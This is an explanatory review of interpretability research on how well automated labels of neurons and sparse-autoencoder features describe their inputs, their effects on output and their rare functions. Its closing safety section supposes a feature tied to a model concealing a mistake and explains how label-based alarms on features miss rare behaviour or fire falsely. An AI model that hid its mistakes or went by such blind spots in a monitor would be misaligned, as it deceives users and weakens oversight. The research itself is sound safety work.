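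These figures don't translate directly into failure rates for descriptions. The researchers averaged GPT-2's activations over each text before applying the SAE, although they had trained the SAE on individual tokens. They counted a feature as "rare" if it was active on between 0.5% and 5% of the inputs they used to measure frequency, so the study provides little evidence about features that fire once in a million tokens. A feature should also sometimes stop firing on a paraphrase. If its description is "the word *begin*", not firing on a version that uses "start" supports the description, but it would count against the description "the beginning of an event". Huang, Jiang and colleagues did not compare the features with their descriptions, and they leave open whether the features that stop firing represent concepts a person would recognize.

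## Does a description of a component's inputs say what it does to the output?

A description can accurately identify the text that activates a component and still be wrong about how the component affects the model's output. For the neurons researchers have tested, the usual descriptions predict effects on the output little better than chance. Results for SAE features are more mixed, and some features steer a model as their labels suggest.

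### Detecting "Dallas" and naming a capital

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced this answer through groups of transcoder features they had labelled by hand. One group fires on the word "Dallas". They named another group "say a capital", because it makes the names of capitals more likely to come next.

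They then pushed the activations of one group of features at a time below zero. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the model output the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, it completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

In this sentence, the "Dallas" features activate features for Texas, which lead to "Austin". The label "Dallas" describes the input correctly, but nobody could guess from it that the features help produce "Austin". For "say a capital", the inputs are uninformative. A feature like this is useful just before the name of a capital, so the words on which it fires may have little in common except what follows them. Lindsey and colleagues present this as a success case, and they got satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

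Feature browsers label some components by their inputs and others by their outputs. Neuronpedia lists a feature of Gemma 2 9B as "mentions of the city of Dallas" and a component of Qwen3-1.7B as "say Texas". The tokens that the Qwen component promotes most are spellings of "Texas", followed by "Houston" and "Dallas".

An SAE feature's effect on the output can differ from what its inputs suggest, because the SAE uses separate numbers for the two. The weights w determine when the feature fires, and the direction d is what it adds to the model's activations. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) treats the encoder, which contains w, as the part that detects and the decoder, which contains d, as the part that generates. Examples of text that activates the feature are evidence about w, but the feature's effect on the output depends on d and on how later layers process it.

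### An early test of GPT-4's descriptions

Huang and colleagues tested whether descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons, which Bills and colleagues had generated with GPT-4, matched both the neurons' inputs and their effects on the output. They sampled 300 neurons whose descriptions had a simulation score of at least 0.8, so these should have been the most reliable descriptions.

Huang and colleagues' observational test measured only whether neurons fired. For each description, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit it and put them into sentences, and the researchers checked whether the neuron fired. They also collected text on which the neuron did fire and had GPT-3.5 judge whether it fit the description. They report a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50. As they define these terms, the neurons did not fire on about a third of the words that fit their descriptions, and half of the text that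 made them fire did not fit. For instance, the neuron for "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another.

For the effect on the output, Huang and colleagues used an intervention that works as follows:

1. Run the model on "The year after 2000 is" and record a neuron's activation.
2. Run it on "The year after 2023 is", but replace the neuron's activation with the recorded one.
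3. If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer "2001" instead of "2024".

A single neuron might be too weak to change an answer, so they also swapped groups of neurons. They chose concepts that cover about 80,000 of the neuron descriptions, such as numbers, verbs and locations, and built tasks that depend on them. One task was to complete "The capital of Canada is". They ranked the neurons in three ways: at random, by how well GPT-4's descriptions fit the concept, and by how closely the neurons' activations tracked the relevant words. Then they swapped the top 1%, 6%, 12% and so on of each ranking.

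On most tasks, the neurons chosen by description had about as much effect as random ones. Neurons described as responding to numbers had somewhat more effect than random ones, but far less than those chosen by their activations. Huang and colleagues conclude that using the descriptions to decide which neurons to edit works about as well as picking neurons at random.

The failure is only partly due to neurons being a poor unit of analysis. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons whose activations best tracked the concept accounted for 80% of the whole layer's effect, so good descriptions could have identified influential neurons. This comparison is a little unfair to the descriptions, because the researchers measured the activations on the test inputs. But Huang and colleagues never found a task in which swapping one neuron changed the model's behaviour in the expected way, so even a perfect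 description of one of these neurons might not predict a visible effect.

### Describing a feature by the words it promotes

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, developed two ways to describe the output side.

**VocabProj** uses the fact that a language model ends by multiplying its internal list of numbers by a matrix U, which gives a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary. VocabProj applies this last step directly to the feature's direction d:

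scores = U · norm(d)

Here "norm" is the model's usual rescaling before the last step. The explainer receives the 50 tokens with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest, and writes a description. Computing the scores takes one matrix multiplication and no input text, but it ignores what later layers do to the direction. As expected, the method works worse for features in early layers.

**TokenChange** runs the model on 32 random passages of 32 tokens each, once normally and once with the feature held at a high value. It averages the change in each token's score over all positions and gives the explainer the tokens whose scores changed most. Because the feature's influence passes through the later layers, TokenChange measures its actual effect on the output.

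Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared these with MaxAct, the standard method, which here used the five sentences that activate a feature most strongly. Every description took two tests:

- **Input test:** Gemini 1.5 Pro writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passes if the average activation is higher on the first five.
- **Output test:** The model writes texts while the researchers amplify the feature, and more texts while they amplify each of two random features. The description passes if GPT-4o mini, given the description and the three sets of texts, picks the right set. Chance is 33%.

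The table shows the percentage of descriptions that passed. "Pooled" means the explainer wrote one description from all three kinds of evidence, and "joined" means the researchers put the three separate descriptions one after another. The residual stream is the running list of numbers that each layer reads and updates.

| Components | Test | MaxAct | VocabProj | TokenChange | Pooled | Joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
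| Gemma 2 SAE features, residual stream | Input | 57 | 50 | 45 | 67 | 58 |
| | Output | 49 | 57 | 55 | 65 | 67 |
| Gemma 2 SAE features, MLP | Input | 50 | 21 | 22 | 56 | 32 |
| | Output | 35 | 37 | 40 | 49 | 50 |
| Llama 3.1 SAE features, residual stream | Input | 30 | 18 | 21 | 36 | 29 |
| | Output | 72 | 64 | 72 | 71 | 75 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct neurons | Input | 86 | 71 | 74 | 86 | 85 |
| | Output | 37 | 46 | 44 | 42 | 45 |

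The gap is clearest for the neurons. The standard descriptions passed the input test 86% of the time but scored only a few points above chance on the output test. Someone who saw only the input result would think these descriptions were very good.

The gap is smaller for SAE features. On the output test for Llama SAE features, MaxAct did as well as TokenChange and better than VocabProj, although Gur-Arieh and colleagues conclude that MaxAct does better on inputs and the new methods do better on outputs. Many of the Llama features probably promote words similar to those they fire on.

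Combining the evidence clearly helped for Gemma's residual-stream features, where the pooled description scored 8 to 10 points higher than the best single method on both tests. It helped less elsewhere, and for the neurons VocabProj alone was slightly ahead on the output test. Joined descriptions generally did best on outputs, while pooled ones did best on inputs. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also had a language model summarize the separate descriptions into one text, which did consistently worse. This is fairly direct evidence that merging the input and output descriptions into one summary loses useful information.

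The output test is noisy and lenient, since a vague description can pass if it fits the feature's texts better than the texts of two random features. Neither output method separates promoted words from suppressed ones, so a description could mention "war" when the feature makes "war" less likely. The methods also can't describe features that are hard to express as tokens, such as one that tracks position in a text.

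### How the two descriptions relate

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the MaxAct and VocabProj descriptions of 100 Gemma features by hand. The two descriptions were similar for 41 features. For 23, they covered different aspects of the feature that made sense together, and for another 23 the output description was a broader version of the input description. The remaining 13 pairs had no clear relation. The researchers considered only descriptions that had passed both tests, so the comparison leaves out features for which either description was wrong.

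One of their examples is a feature that fires mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance and promotes the concept of war. "Business competition" would be a reasonable label for its inputs and "war" for its outputs, but either label alone is misleading. Together they suggest that the feature helps to produce phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war".

Output descriptions can also help when there are no activating examples to read. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 "dead" Gemma features, which had never fired on the text Neuronpedia used, and built prompts from the words each feature promotes or suppresses. They got 62% of the residual-stream features to fire, but only 9% of the MLP features. In 73% of the successes, the prompt was just the start-of-text marker and one token. This shows that the features can fire, but not that they have any role in ordinary text.

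### Reproducing Anthropic's results with coffee

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt tried to reproduce the main results of Templeton and colleagues on Llama 3.1 8B, using public SAEs and automatically written labels, and the basic results held up. A layer 18 feature labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms" fires on "coffee" and "espresso", and on their German and Japanese equivalents. When they amplified it, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. When they made it negative, a sentence that should have ended in "coffee" no longer did. Features for sadness and for phrases like "would have" also affected the output as their labels suggest.

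Another feature, in layer 29, is labeled "references to coffee" but responds to the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". Ronge and colleagues suppressed the feature and gave the model the start of a sentence about people at a funeral lowering something. The model used words like "casket" instead of "coffin".

Here the feature's inputs match its effect on the output, and only the label is wrong. The same is true of a feature labeled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences", which also fires on "exposure" in photography. Suppressing it removed the word from a text about camera settings. Such errors would mislead someone trying to steer the model, but a better description of the inputs would have prevented them.

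Labels were also a poor guide to choosing among similar features. Ronge and colleagues found over 150 features whose labels mention coffee. Three of these, in different layers, share the label "references to coffee" but fire on different words and change the output differently.

Even with a sensible label, the effect of steering depended on several choices:

- **Layer:** Steering worked best in the middle of the model. In early layers it tended to make the output chaotic, and in late layers it often did little.
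- **Strength:** With a tennis feature at strength 1, the model's favourite sport changed from baseball to soccer. At strength 2 it became tennis. A feature for the health effects of coffee made the model's favourite drink coffee at strength 5 but "a simple cup of hot tea" at strengths 6 and 8.
- **Context:** A feature with the label "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" fires after "cup of" or "drank", even if the drink is poison, but not on the word "coffee" alone. A pigeon feature changed the model's example of a bird from a hummingbird to an American robin, at all three strengths that the researchers report.

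A component's effect on the output can depend on a single position in the text. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet, Lindsey and colleagues could change the planned last word, "rabbit", by steering features at the line break before the second line. Steering the same features at other positions had no effect.

The examples from Ronge and colleagues show that failures are easy to find, but not how common they are. They chose a small number of features and mostly report one continuation for each setting. The model picks its words partly at random, so almost any small disturbance could change the text's topic from baseball to soccer. Testing whether the tennis feature promotes soccer would require many continuations and a comparison with random features.

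### When steering fails although the description is right

Steering tests what a component causes, so a failed attempt doesn't refute a description of what makes it fire. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives an example from layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model. The feature fires on the word "primary", and the tokens that VocabProj would find are also forms of "primary". Moderate steering did not bring the word into the text. With very strong steering, the model wrote "school" again and again, as if continuing from "primary". "The word *primary*" is still a good description of this feature's inputs, and it helps explain the strange output.

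A feature in layer 22 shows the reverse pattern. It promotes forms of "hair", but none of the tokens on which it fires most strongly are among them. Steering it at a suitable strength produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

Arad and colleagues measured both properties in 100 features from each layer of two Gemma 2 models. The input score is the share of a feature's most strongly activating tokens that are also among the 20 tokens its direction promotes most. The output score is the change in a rank-weighted probability when they amplify the feature after the neutral prompt "In my experience,":

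output score = P(after) − P(before), where P = (1 − r/V) · p

Here p is the probability of the most likely token among those 20, r is that token's rank among all possible next tokens, and V is the size of the vocabulary. A feature scores high if amplifying it makes one of those 20 tokens a likely continuation.

High input scores were common in the first half of the model and high output scores in the last third, and few features had both. This seems to conflict with the finding by Ronge and colleagues that steering late layers does little. The difference may come from the models or from the steering strength. Arad and colleagues set their steering strength relative to the strongest activation at that point in the model. Activations tend to be larger in late layers, so a fixed strength would be relatively weak there.

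Choosing features by output score made steering work better. Arad and colleagues tested this on AxBench, which rates steered text on whether it contains the concept, is fluent and follows instructions. Using SAE features from two layers of Gemma 2 9B, they scored 0.29 and 0.39. Dropping features with low output scores raised this to 0.55 and 0.47, an improvement of about 90% in one layer and 20% in the other. They describe a two- to threefold improvement, but that is relative to the 0.19 and 0.14 that earlier researchers had reported. Asking the model for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07 in both layers.

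How strongly a feature must be steered to affect the output also varies for reasons unrelated to its description. According to *Look Before You Steer* (2026), steering a feature pushes the model along the directions of similar features too, and these can add to the intended effect. A feature without similar features must be steered more strongly. If researchers steer every feature at the same strength, some isolated features will seem to have no effect even though their descriptions are correct.

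Input descriptions are not a reliable guide to effects, even though one failed attempt is not enough reason to reject a description. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compared scores based on activations with the measured effects of steering. Among the directions with the largest scores, the score had the opposite sign to the steering effect in 21% to 50% of cases, depending on the setting. Strong activations may account for much of a component's effect without showing what that effect is.

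### What a description of both sides needs

A description needs at least two separate statements, one of what makes the component fire and one of which continuations it makes more or less likely. For the business feature, these could be "fires on text about competition in business and finance" and "promotes *war*". The second statement should specify whether the component promotes or suppresses the words, because the attention head that McDougall and colleagues studied responds to a repeated word by making it *less* likely. If the evidence comes from steering, the description should also include the steering strength and the kind of prompt, since the same feature can produce coffee at one strength and tea at the next.

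Whether it matters more to know a feature's inputs or its effect on the output depends on the use. Someone who monitors a model for a topic needs to know when the feature fires, and the layer 8 feature is a good detector of "primary" even though it is useless for steering. Someone who wants to change the output needs to know the feature's effect, and should test it by intervention because a projection onto the vocabulary can miss what later layers do.

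For some components, a label that omits the effect on the output is wrong. Parkhamchuk and Payne, in *automating interpretability with agents 2*, checked the standard pipeline's descriptions of 50 Gemma features by hand. Seven of the features seemed to be mainly about predicting the next token, but the pipeline had described them by their inputs. One of the seven anticipates words related to applications.

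Adding information about a component's output takes little compute, since VocabProj needs no examples, and some tools now do it. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* announced an explainer that also uses the tokens a feature promotes and is better at recognizing "say X" features. But the explainer still condenses the evidence into one short label, and a label such as "say Texas" leaves out which texts make the component fire.

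## Would the usual scores show that something is missing?

The usual scores often fail to show that a description is incomplete. The test passages are a poor sample of the text a model normally processes, so a description can score well while leaving out much of what a component does. Some scores detect such omissions much better than others.

### A test that favours broad descriptions

EleutherAI's example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't" shows how much the scores depend on the test passages. Suppose a corpus contains a million passages. "Stop" appears in 10,000 of them, and the feature fires in 1,000 of those, after "don't" in 600 and after "won't" in 400. The table shows how the two descriptions score if the second model applies them perfectly. Half the passages in the detection test are random ones where the feature doesn't fire, as in the test of Paulo and colleagues.

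| Measure | "the word *stop*" | "*stop* after *don't*" |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity (the feature fires; does the description fit?) | 100% | 60% |
| Sensitivity (the description fits; does the feature fire?) | 10% | 100% |
| Expected detection score | 99.5% | 80% |
| Correlation over the whole corpus | 0.31 | 0.77 |

The broad description gets an almost perfect detection score, although the feature doesn't fire in nine out of ten passages that contain "stop". Only about one in 100 of the random passages contains the word, so the test rarely includes cases where it appears without "don't" or "won't". The narrow description produces no false positives, but it loses 20 points because the test does count missed firings.

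The example is made up, but real features are about this rare. Paulo and colleagues note that most features are active in less than 0.1% of their data. They acknowledge that random negatives therefore can't show whether a feature fires on a token in general or only in a specific context. They expect this problem to get worse as SAEs grow and their features become more specific.

Simulation scoring has the same bias. EleutherAI points out that the second model could mark "stop" in every context and still get a high correlation. Fuzzing could in principle do better, because its wrong answers come from the same passages as its right ones. But EleutherAI inspected the results by hand and found that the second model failed to recognize misplaced markers, even though they surrounded randomly chosen tokens.

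### Testing near the top of the range

A test can also miss errors if it uses only passages that resemble the explainer's examples. Paulo and colleagues compared descriptions based on a feature's strongest examples with descriptions based on its whole activation range. Those based on the strongest examples were better at rejecting passages in which the feature did not fire, but their accuracy fell faster as activations got weaker. They note that testing only on the most activating examples would not have revealed this.

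For one feature, an explainer shown only the strongest examples described buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. That description scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. With examples from the whole range, the description also mentioned "buff" and the television character Buffy, and the scores rose to 0.95 and 0.93. For a feature about food and leftovers, the strongest examples worked better. They led to a clear description that scored 0.89 on both tests, while examples from the whole range led to a vague one about prepositions and articles that scored 0.57 and 0.54. So a test should cover the whole range even when the explainer does better with only the strongest examples.

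A small experiment from 2026 seems to show that a label can fail on examples just below the strongest ones. The forum post *How a failed experiment broke (and fixed) my view on feature labels* sampled 40 features from an SAE for Google's Gemma 3 27B, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label each one from its five strongest examples, and tested the labels on the next ten. Average detection and fuzzing scores were close to chance. For one feature, the top three examples were about making money on Redbubble, a print-on-demand website. The fourth looked like an FAQ from an online honey shop, the seventh was a note about a software fix, and the eighth was an article about an Indian bandit.

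The post's author suspects that either the labels or the tests were broken. The experiment doesn't show which, because it didn't test the scoring on labels known to be good. Another method, which started from a model's verbal explanations of the activations, also scored near chance. Examples six to fifteen are still among the strongest in the sample unless a feature fires very rarely, so weak activations may not explain the low scores. Paulo and colleagues got scores well above chance with similar tests, which makes a problem with this setup more plausible.

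Even when tested on the whole corpus, a label can score well while missing weak firings if the score is a correlation. The label "bridge" had a correlation of 0.92 with the invented bridge feature's true activations, although it missed 95% of the firings. Adding random passages to a test on the passages with the strongest firings would hardly help, because a random sample of 1,000 tokens would contain about one weak firing.

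The reconstruction scores of SAEs have a similar weakness. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found models in which a single direction accounts for almost all the activation variance. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. The overall score understated this error by a factor of about 890. In both cases, a score weighted by size can be nearly perfect because one large part is captured accurately.

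### Removing correct labels and adding wrong ones

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested the scores themselves in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. They expressed each evaluation as a comparison between two lists, one showing a component's activation on every input and the other showing whether the described concept is present. This let them compare 18 metrics on the same data.

They illustrate the problem with a neuron for pets and six pictures, of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron fires on the dogs and the cat. Specificity, which they call recall, is 1 for both "pet" and "animal", because every picture that makes the neuron fire shows an animal. Sensitivity, which they call precision, is 1 for "pet", "dog" and "cat". Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of pictures that show the concept *and* make the neuron fire by the number that do either. It is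 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog", 0.5 for "animal" and 0.33 for "cat", so the right description scores highest.

Their two sanity checks generalize this example. They start with the correct concept for a neuron and either remove half of its labels at random or add wrong ones until there are twice as many. The score should fall in both cases. A metric passes if its score falls by more than 0.001 for over 90% of neurons, both in real image and language models and in simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly. These are some of the results for real neurons:

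| Metric | Score fell after removing labels | Score fell after adding labels | Passed overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity alone | 98.7% | 0% | No |
| Sensitivity alone | 45.7% | 99.8% | No |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | No |
| Correlation, top and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% | No |
| Correlation, representative inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% | Yes |
| F1 score | 93.7% | 99.8% | Yes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Yes |

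The F1 score combines specificity and sensitivity, and is low if either is low. Cosine similarity also passed, as did AUPRC, which summarizes the trade-off between precision and recall over all thresholds. The other 13 metrics failed or gave inconclusive results.

The usual scores do badly here. Simulation scoring typically uses a correlation on top and random passages, which failed, although the same correlation on representative inputs passed. A detection score from equal numbers of firing and silent passages also failed. It amounts to balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two groups. As in the "stop" example, these scores fail because the wrong labels for a rare concept cover such a small share of the silent inputs that they barely show up in a random sample. In the simulations, the added labels noticeably changed every metric except specificity for neurons that fire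 on more than 10% of inputs, but for rarer neurons the change in the failing metrics approached zero.

In another test, Oikarinen and colleagues used neurons with a known role, such as those in the last layer of an image classifier, and checked whether each metric ranked the right descriptions above the wrong ones. A perfect ranking would score 1. Correlation had the highest score, 0.88, but it scored only 0.66 with top and random inputs.

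Oikarinen and colleagues stress that passing the sanity checks is a minimum requirement. The checks remove labels at random, while a real description tends to omit particular cases, such as weak activations. The label "bridge", for example, has a high correlation, but its F1 score is only about 0.10 if every firing counts and 1 if only firings above strength 1 count. Two metrics that pass the checks can therefore give the same description very different scores, and a metric's score can depend heavily on the threshold.

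### Functions with known exceptions

Nobody knows the correct description of most real components, so it is hard to tell how often explainers leave something out. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) therefore provides more than 2,000 artificial functions whose correct descriptions are known. Some have an exception in a small part of their domain. For example, one returns a country's capital unless the country is in South America, in which case it returns "undefined". A language model chooses inputs to try and then has to describe the function.

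The best agent, based on GPT-4, failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. This figure includes every kind of failure, not only missed exceptions. Schwettmann and colleagues conclude that the descriptions capture a function's overall behaviour but miss local details, and that the models may overlook small exceptions. Newer models would probably search more thoroughly.

A better explainer wouldn't fix the scoring, though. For functions like the one for capitals, a second model reads the description and picks the correct input-output pair from three options, ten times. Only two of the ten questions test the exception. If the description omits South America, the model can still get the other eight right, for a score of at least 0.8. It might also get the last two right, because the wrong options come from other functions and may fit the description worse than "Peru, undefined" does.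 In their examples, Schwettmann and colleagues mark a description as a failure only when it scores below a third, the level expected from guessing.

Their test for numerical functions has the same gap. An exception can be an interval 5 to 20 units long, which is 2% to 8% of the 256-unit range the test covers. The explainer's code passes if its average squared error is below 10% of the function's average square, so code that ignores the exception can easily pass.

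### Writing text from a description

Some tests, like the input test of Gur-Arieh and colleagues, have a language model write texts from a description and check whether they activate the feature. These tests identify many broad descriptions that detection scoring would accept. The description "the word *stop*" would score badly, since most sentences with "stop" don't activate the feature. EleutherAI tried such a test on 300 descriptions and found that a significant fraction produced no activating sentences.

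*SAEExplainer* applied the test to labels published on Neuronpedia for features in two layers each of three models. With the site's default labels, written by GPT-4o mini, between 16% and 38% of the texts triggered the feature, depending on the layer. With labels written by GPT-5, 19% to 54% did. Some labels produced no activation, including the one about third-person singular verbs for the feature that responds to "Hates" in film titles, even though the generated text contained several such verbs.

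A small change in a description's wording can decide the result. An early version of the SAEExplainer system described a feature as "references to naval ships and their specifications". That label would look fine to someone skimming the examples, but none of the texts triggered the feature. The final version's description mentions shipbuilding, the commissioning of ships (particularly in the Royal Navy), and what became of them, and all the texts triggered the feature.

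However, the test tends to favour descriptions that are too narrow. "*Stop* after *don't*" would get a perfect score, because every text that fits it activates the feature, and none would reveal that the description omits "won't". Oikarinen and colleagues found the same bias in metrics that rely on generated inputs, and advise against using them alone. SAEExplainer's descriptions did best on this test, with 27% to 58%, but it was trained to favour descriptions whose generated texts included a very strong activation. This rewards a description for finding one reliable trigger, even if it omits all the others.

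### Is the description bad, or the feature?

A low score could mean that the explainer missed a clear pattern or that there is no clear pattern to find. In the first case, someone should rewrite the description, while in the second, a rewrite won't help much. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, try to separate these cases with four measures:

- **Clarity:** Do texts that a language model writes from the description activate the component more than random texts do?
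- **Responsiveness:** Among natural texts, do those that clearly contain the concept activate it more than those without the concept?
- **Purity:** Are the strongest activations exclusively on texts that contain the concept?
- **Faithfulness:** Does changing the component's activation make the model write about the concept more often?

For example, one feature fires on the expression "under someone's belt", but its description was "belt". Clarity was low because the generated texts about belts didn't activate the feature. Responsiveness and purity were high because the natural texts that did activate it contained the word. The feature is good, but its description is imprecise. Another feature fires strongly on the word "each" but also on many unrelated words, so clarity and purity were low, and a better description might not exist.

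Low purity shows that the component responds strongly to something the description leaves out, but not whether that is random text or a second mode that is easy to describe. Puri and colleagues allow a description to cover several unrelated topics, so listing them could raise the purity of a polysemantic component without changing the component. Their clarity score can be high even when the description is too narrow, for the same reason as in the previous test.

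Puri and colleagues also give direct evidence that descriptions with high simulation scores can still omit things. They evaluated published descriptions of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, written by an explainer trained on high-scoring examples. Many had high simulation scores but low purity. The 10% with the highest simulation scores were only slightly better than average on clarity and responsiveness, and they were worse than average on purity. Choosing descriptions by simulation score would therefore have selected slightly more polysemantic neurons than choosing at random.

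In Puri and colleagues' comparison on Gemma 2 2B, SAE features had higher average purity than neurons (0.69 against 0.61) but lower clarity (0.57 against 0.67). They traced the lower clarity partly to features like the "belt" feature, whose descriptions come close to the right concept but aren't precise enough to produce activating text. This is fairly good news for SAEs, since a more careful explainer could fix such descriptions.

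### Sorting 16,384 features

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, tried to diagnose a whole dictionary of SAE features from a late layer of Gemma 2 9B. Each feature had 20 examples from across its activation range and descriptions from three language models, with fuzzing, detection and embedding scores for each description. Three interpretability researchers separately used this evidence to sort features into five categories. Each gave 85 to 106 features a final category by hand, and a classifier extended their judgements to the rest:

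| Category | Researcher 1 | Researcher 2 | Researcher 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | 51.3% | 46.2% | 44.7% |
| Noisy: no coherent pattern in the examples | 43.5% | 45.0% | 46.5% |
| Missed syntax: a shared word part or other surface pattern | 0.4% | 7.2% | 5.0% |
| Missed context: a shared topic, domain or tone | 4.5% | 1.5% | 3.6% |
| Incoherent splitting: two features divide a concept arbitrarily | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

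If these shares are right, explainers missed a clear pattern in only 5% to 9% of features, and better prompts would help little with the much larger noisy group. But some features labeled "noisy" may be interpretable. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that polysemantic features and features best described by their outputs might deserve their own category. A researcher who looks for one pattern in 20 examples could easily label a feature with four modes as noise.

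The percentages are also much less certain than they look. Kim and colleagues checked the labels behind them against a reference set of 233 features, which a language model and one author had labelled with more time. They used macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of the five categories. The researchers' labels scored 0.60 to 0.65, but the classifier's scored only 0.23 to 0.29. Nearly all the labels in the table come from the classifier. The reference set contains many ambiguous features, which makes the classifier look worse than it would on a random sample. Still, the agreement on a large noisy group is more trustworthy than the exact shares, and the split between missed syntax and missed context is unreliable.

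When Kim and colleagues also sorted the features by scores alone, they correctly identified only 10% of the noisy features in the reference set and classified 58% as well explained. The researchers' results, including the classifier's labels, identified 67% to 87%. Part of the difference comes from a lenient threshold, which let a description pass with an average score of 0.35 even though random guessing should give 0.5. A higher threshold would have rejected more noisy features, but probably also more good descriptions. The result therefore shows that this use of scores fails badly, but it is weaker evidence against scores in general.

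Some errors don't show up when each feature is scored separately. One researcher found a feature that fires on words starting with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", and another that fires on "state". Each description fitted its own examples, but the first feature seemed to cover every "sta" word except "state". The exception became visible only when the researcher compared the two sets of examples.

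### What a fair test needs

A fair test would report specificity and sensitivity separately, because each requires a different sample. For specificity, researchers should sample passages where the component fires, covering every band of its activation range, and check how many fit the description. They should report the result for each band along with the band's share of all firings, because an average over equally sized samples could hide that most firings are in a band the description doesn't fit.

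To measure sensitivity, researchers should start with passages that fit the description and check how often the component fires, because a random sample of the corpus contains very few such passages when the concept is rare. In the "stop" example, the feature would fire in only about ten of 100 passages containing the word, and the error would be obvious. A text search can find passages with a particular word. For more abstract concepts, a language model or an embedding search could propose candidates, although the results would then depend on how that tool selects matches.

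The test also needs hard negatives, passages that don't activate the feature but nearly fit its description or closely resemble text that does activate it. EleutherAI suggests replacing the active tokens with synonyms or changing the relevant context, to find out which of the two matters. Passages that activate a similar feature can also serve as hard negatives. Paulo and colleagues cite evidence that many current descriptions can't distinguish between very similar features. Researchers would have to check that the tested feature doesn't activate on these passages, since similar features often activate together.

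Detecting rare behaviour takes many more examples than the usual tests provide. If a component does something different in 1% of its firings, a random sample of 100 firings has a 37% chance of containing no such case, and a sample of 300 has a 5% chance. Even in the larger sample, about three unusual passages would lower the specificity by only one percentage point, so someone would have to read the exceptions instead of relying on the score. Sampling from every activation band won't help much if the rare cases activate the component about as strongly as the common ones. The test then has to include the kinds of text where the rare behaviour occurs.

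## Do the behaviours a description leaves out matter for safety?

Some of them probably do, but the evidence has a gap. Researchers have found features that influence dangerous behaviour in ways their labels don't suggest, but the studies don't show that a component's *rare* functions are responsible. The worry combines three claims:

1. Some components have rare-context functions, so in a small share of their firings they do something different from the rest.
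2. Descriptions omit these functions.
3. The omitted functions drive behaviour that matters for safety, such as deceiving a user or breaking into a system.

The first two claims have good evidence if "rare" means "less common". Oikarinen and Weng studied a neuron whose label, "snow", omits dogs, and Puri and colleagues found similar omissions in descriptions with high simulation scores. Neither finding has an obvious connection to safety. The skin-cancer network of Dreyer and colleagues has a closer connection, since neurons with harmless labels may have kept it sensitive to redness, but nobody tested this.

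### Why rare functions are easy to miss

Suppose that a feature usually fires on text about computer security, but one firing in a thousand occurs when the model is about to conceal a mistake. If an explainer reads 40 randomly chosen firings, the chance that none of them shows the second function is 0.999⁴⁰, or 96%. More generally, n random examples miss a function that makes up a share p of the firings with probability

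(1 − p)ⁿ

A 95% chance of seeing the function at least once takes about 3/p examples:

| Share of firings | Chance that 40 examples miss it | Examples needed for a 95% chance of seeing it once |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5% | 29 |
| 1% | 67% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 96% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 99.6% | about 30,000 |

Seeing a rare function once may not be enough, because an explainer can dismiss a single odd example as noise. If the function accounts for 0.1% of a component's firings, the explainer would have to read about 9,200 firings to have a 95% chance of seeing at least five examples.

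The corpus may contain too few firings of a feature to reveal a rare function. Many of the features that Paulo and colleagues examined fired fewer than 200 times in their whole corpus. If a function accounts for 0.1% of a feature's firings, there is an 82% chance that it never appears in 200 of them, so even an explainer given every firing would probably miss it.

Whether the top-activating examples show a rare function depends on how strongly that function activates the component. If it produces activations of about 5 and the main function often reaches 10, the 40 strongest examples may not include it. A larger corpus makes this worse because it supplies more examples near 10. The opposite can happen too, as with the Golden Gate feature, where the few activations that fit the label are also the strongest.

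A function can also be rare in the explainer's corpus but common when people use the model. For example, web text contains few transcripts of an AI agent with access to a company's servers. A function that accounts for 0.1% of a feature's firings on web text could account for 20% of its firings when the model works as such an agent.

### Using a label as an alarm

*Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* describes a safety measure that would fail because of what a label omits. A developer finds a "code error" feature and shuts the model down if the feature fires too much. But the feature also fires on many things that aren't code errors. A low threshold would cause too many false alarms, while a high one would miss some real errors.

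The problem is worse when the errors are rare. Suppose that the model writes a million passages and 1,000 of them contain a code error. These invented numbers describe a fairly good detector:

| Threshold | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 900 | 100 | 9,000 | 91% |
| High | 300 | 700 | 15 | 5% |

At the low threshold, fewer than 1% of error-free passages set off the alarm. But there are 999 error-free passages for each one with an error, so most alarms are still false.

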